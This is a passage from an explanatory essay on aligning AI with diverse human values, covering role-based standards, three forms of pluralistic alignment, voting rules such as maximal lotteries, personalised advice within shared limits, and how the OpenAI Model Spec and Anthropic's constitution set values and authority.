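In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question whether AI systems should be aligned with people's preferences at all. They argue that preferences don't capture everything people mean by their values, and that some values can't be measured on a single scale. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

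We already judge people in this way. A good travel agent tells the reunion planner about cancellation fees and doesn't push the resort that pays the best commission. The agent doesn't have to share her views on family or know how most customers rank closeness and comfort. People who disagree about how to live can often agree on how a travel agent should treat customers.

This approach works best for narrow jobs with established standards. A general-purpose chatbot might act as a travel agent, tutor and confidant within an hour, and the standards for these roles conflict. A tutor should hold back the answer to an exercise, while an assistant should usually provide it. Traditional roles can also carry the prejudices of the people who shaped them. The people affected would still have to negotiate the standards, so some disagreement would remain.

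### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Other researchers question whether a model must settle on one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), led by Taylor Sorensen, distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people whose values differ. The last column shows how each applies to the 100 planners.

| Form | What the model does | How it might advise on the reunion |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable answers together | Explains the case for closeness, comfort and low cost |
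| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone has chosen | Applies the priority the planner gives it |
| Distributional | Gives answers in the same proportions as a population | Favours closeness in 40% of replies, comfort in 35% and low cost in 25% |

The first form is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. It suits questions on which thoughtful people differ, and it leaves the decision to the user. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, which is itself a value judgement. It also doesn't help when the assistant has to act on a single answer, such as when the planner asks it to book one of the three venues.

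The steerable form avoids this problem because the user picks the perspective. The model has to follow that choice, which is harder for some values, such as achievement and power, than for others. Users can also ask for perspectives that developers may not want to provide.

The distributional form is useful for simulating a survey, where researchers want to know the mix of answers. It is an odd way to give advice, because two planners with identical needs could get opposite recommendations by chance, and if 5% of people held a cruel view, 5% of the advice would reflect it.

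Halpern and colleagues describe another method that uses chance, called a maximal lottery. It gives each reply a probability, chosen so that no other reply, or mix of replies, would beat the lottery on average in a vote. For the 100 planners, it picks closeness 50% of the time, low cost 30% and comfort 20%. Comfort, which came first under the Borda count, is now the least likely choice. So the same votes can produce very different assistants, depending on a voting rule that users never see.

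### Personal advice within shared limits

Many questions can be answered without combining anyone's values. If the planner wants closeness and her neighbour wants comfort, the assistant can give each of them suitable advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system takes this approach by adapting its replies to a person's PVQ profile. The circle among the 100 planners matters only if they must all get the same answer.

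Personal advice still affects other people. Someone planning a trip with her brother who cares only about comfort may choose a resort he can't afford, and he has no say in how the assistant advises her. Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting to each user could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit such adaptation.

The limits have to apply to everyone, so choosing them still requires combining people's values, but on a smaller scale. People who disagree about holidays may well agree that an assistant shouldn't help someone forge a relative's signature. They are less likely to agree on whether it should help a parent read a teenager's messages. The moral graph, which uses people's judgements about which values are wiser, could help here, though it still depends on votes.

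### What OpenAI and Anthropic have decided

OpenAI's current Model Spec comes close to personal advice within shared limits. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it. OpenAI sets firm boundaries, and models remain subject to human oversight. The document names five guiding values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

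Under this approach, the model doesn't need to know how most planners rank closeness and comfort, because it can do what this planner asks. Cases where the five values conflict are harder. If she asks for a message that will shame her brother into paying for the resort, faithfulness is a reason to write it, while care may be a reason to suggest a kinder one. OpenAI removed much of its detailed guidance on style in October because it expects more capable models to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover.

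Anthropic also relies on judgement. Its 2023 constitution listed principles from sources including the UN's human rights declaration and Apple's terms of service, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. The version published in January 2026 is 79 pages long and describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic says no document can anticipate every value that might come up, so it tries to give Claude "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". The less a document specifies, the more the model's advice depends on its defaults, which Pourdavood found to be fairly uniform in an earlier version of Claude.

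The constitution is more specific about who has authority. According to Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026), it puts Anthropic's official decision-making processes first, then the businesses that build products on Claude, then users. This order determines who prevails when instructions conflict, but it doesn't combine the values of users who disagree with one another. Nor does Anthropic set its own principles by public vote.

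Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that calling the document a constitution risks hiding where the power over Claude's behaviour lies. Citizens can usually change a national constitution through their representatives, but Claude's users have no similar way to change this one. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, want Anthropic to tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. That would give outsiders an independent standard for judging Claude. The proposal resembles Gabriel's first route and would face the same objection that human rights are too Western.

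Both companies have asked the public for advice, and OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it hopes more people will help shape AI. But each company decided what to do with the public's advice.
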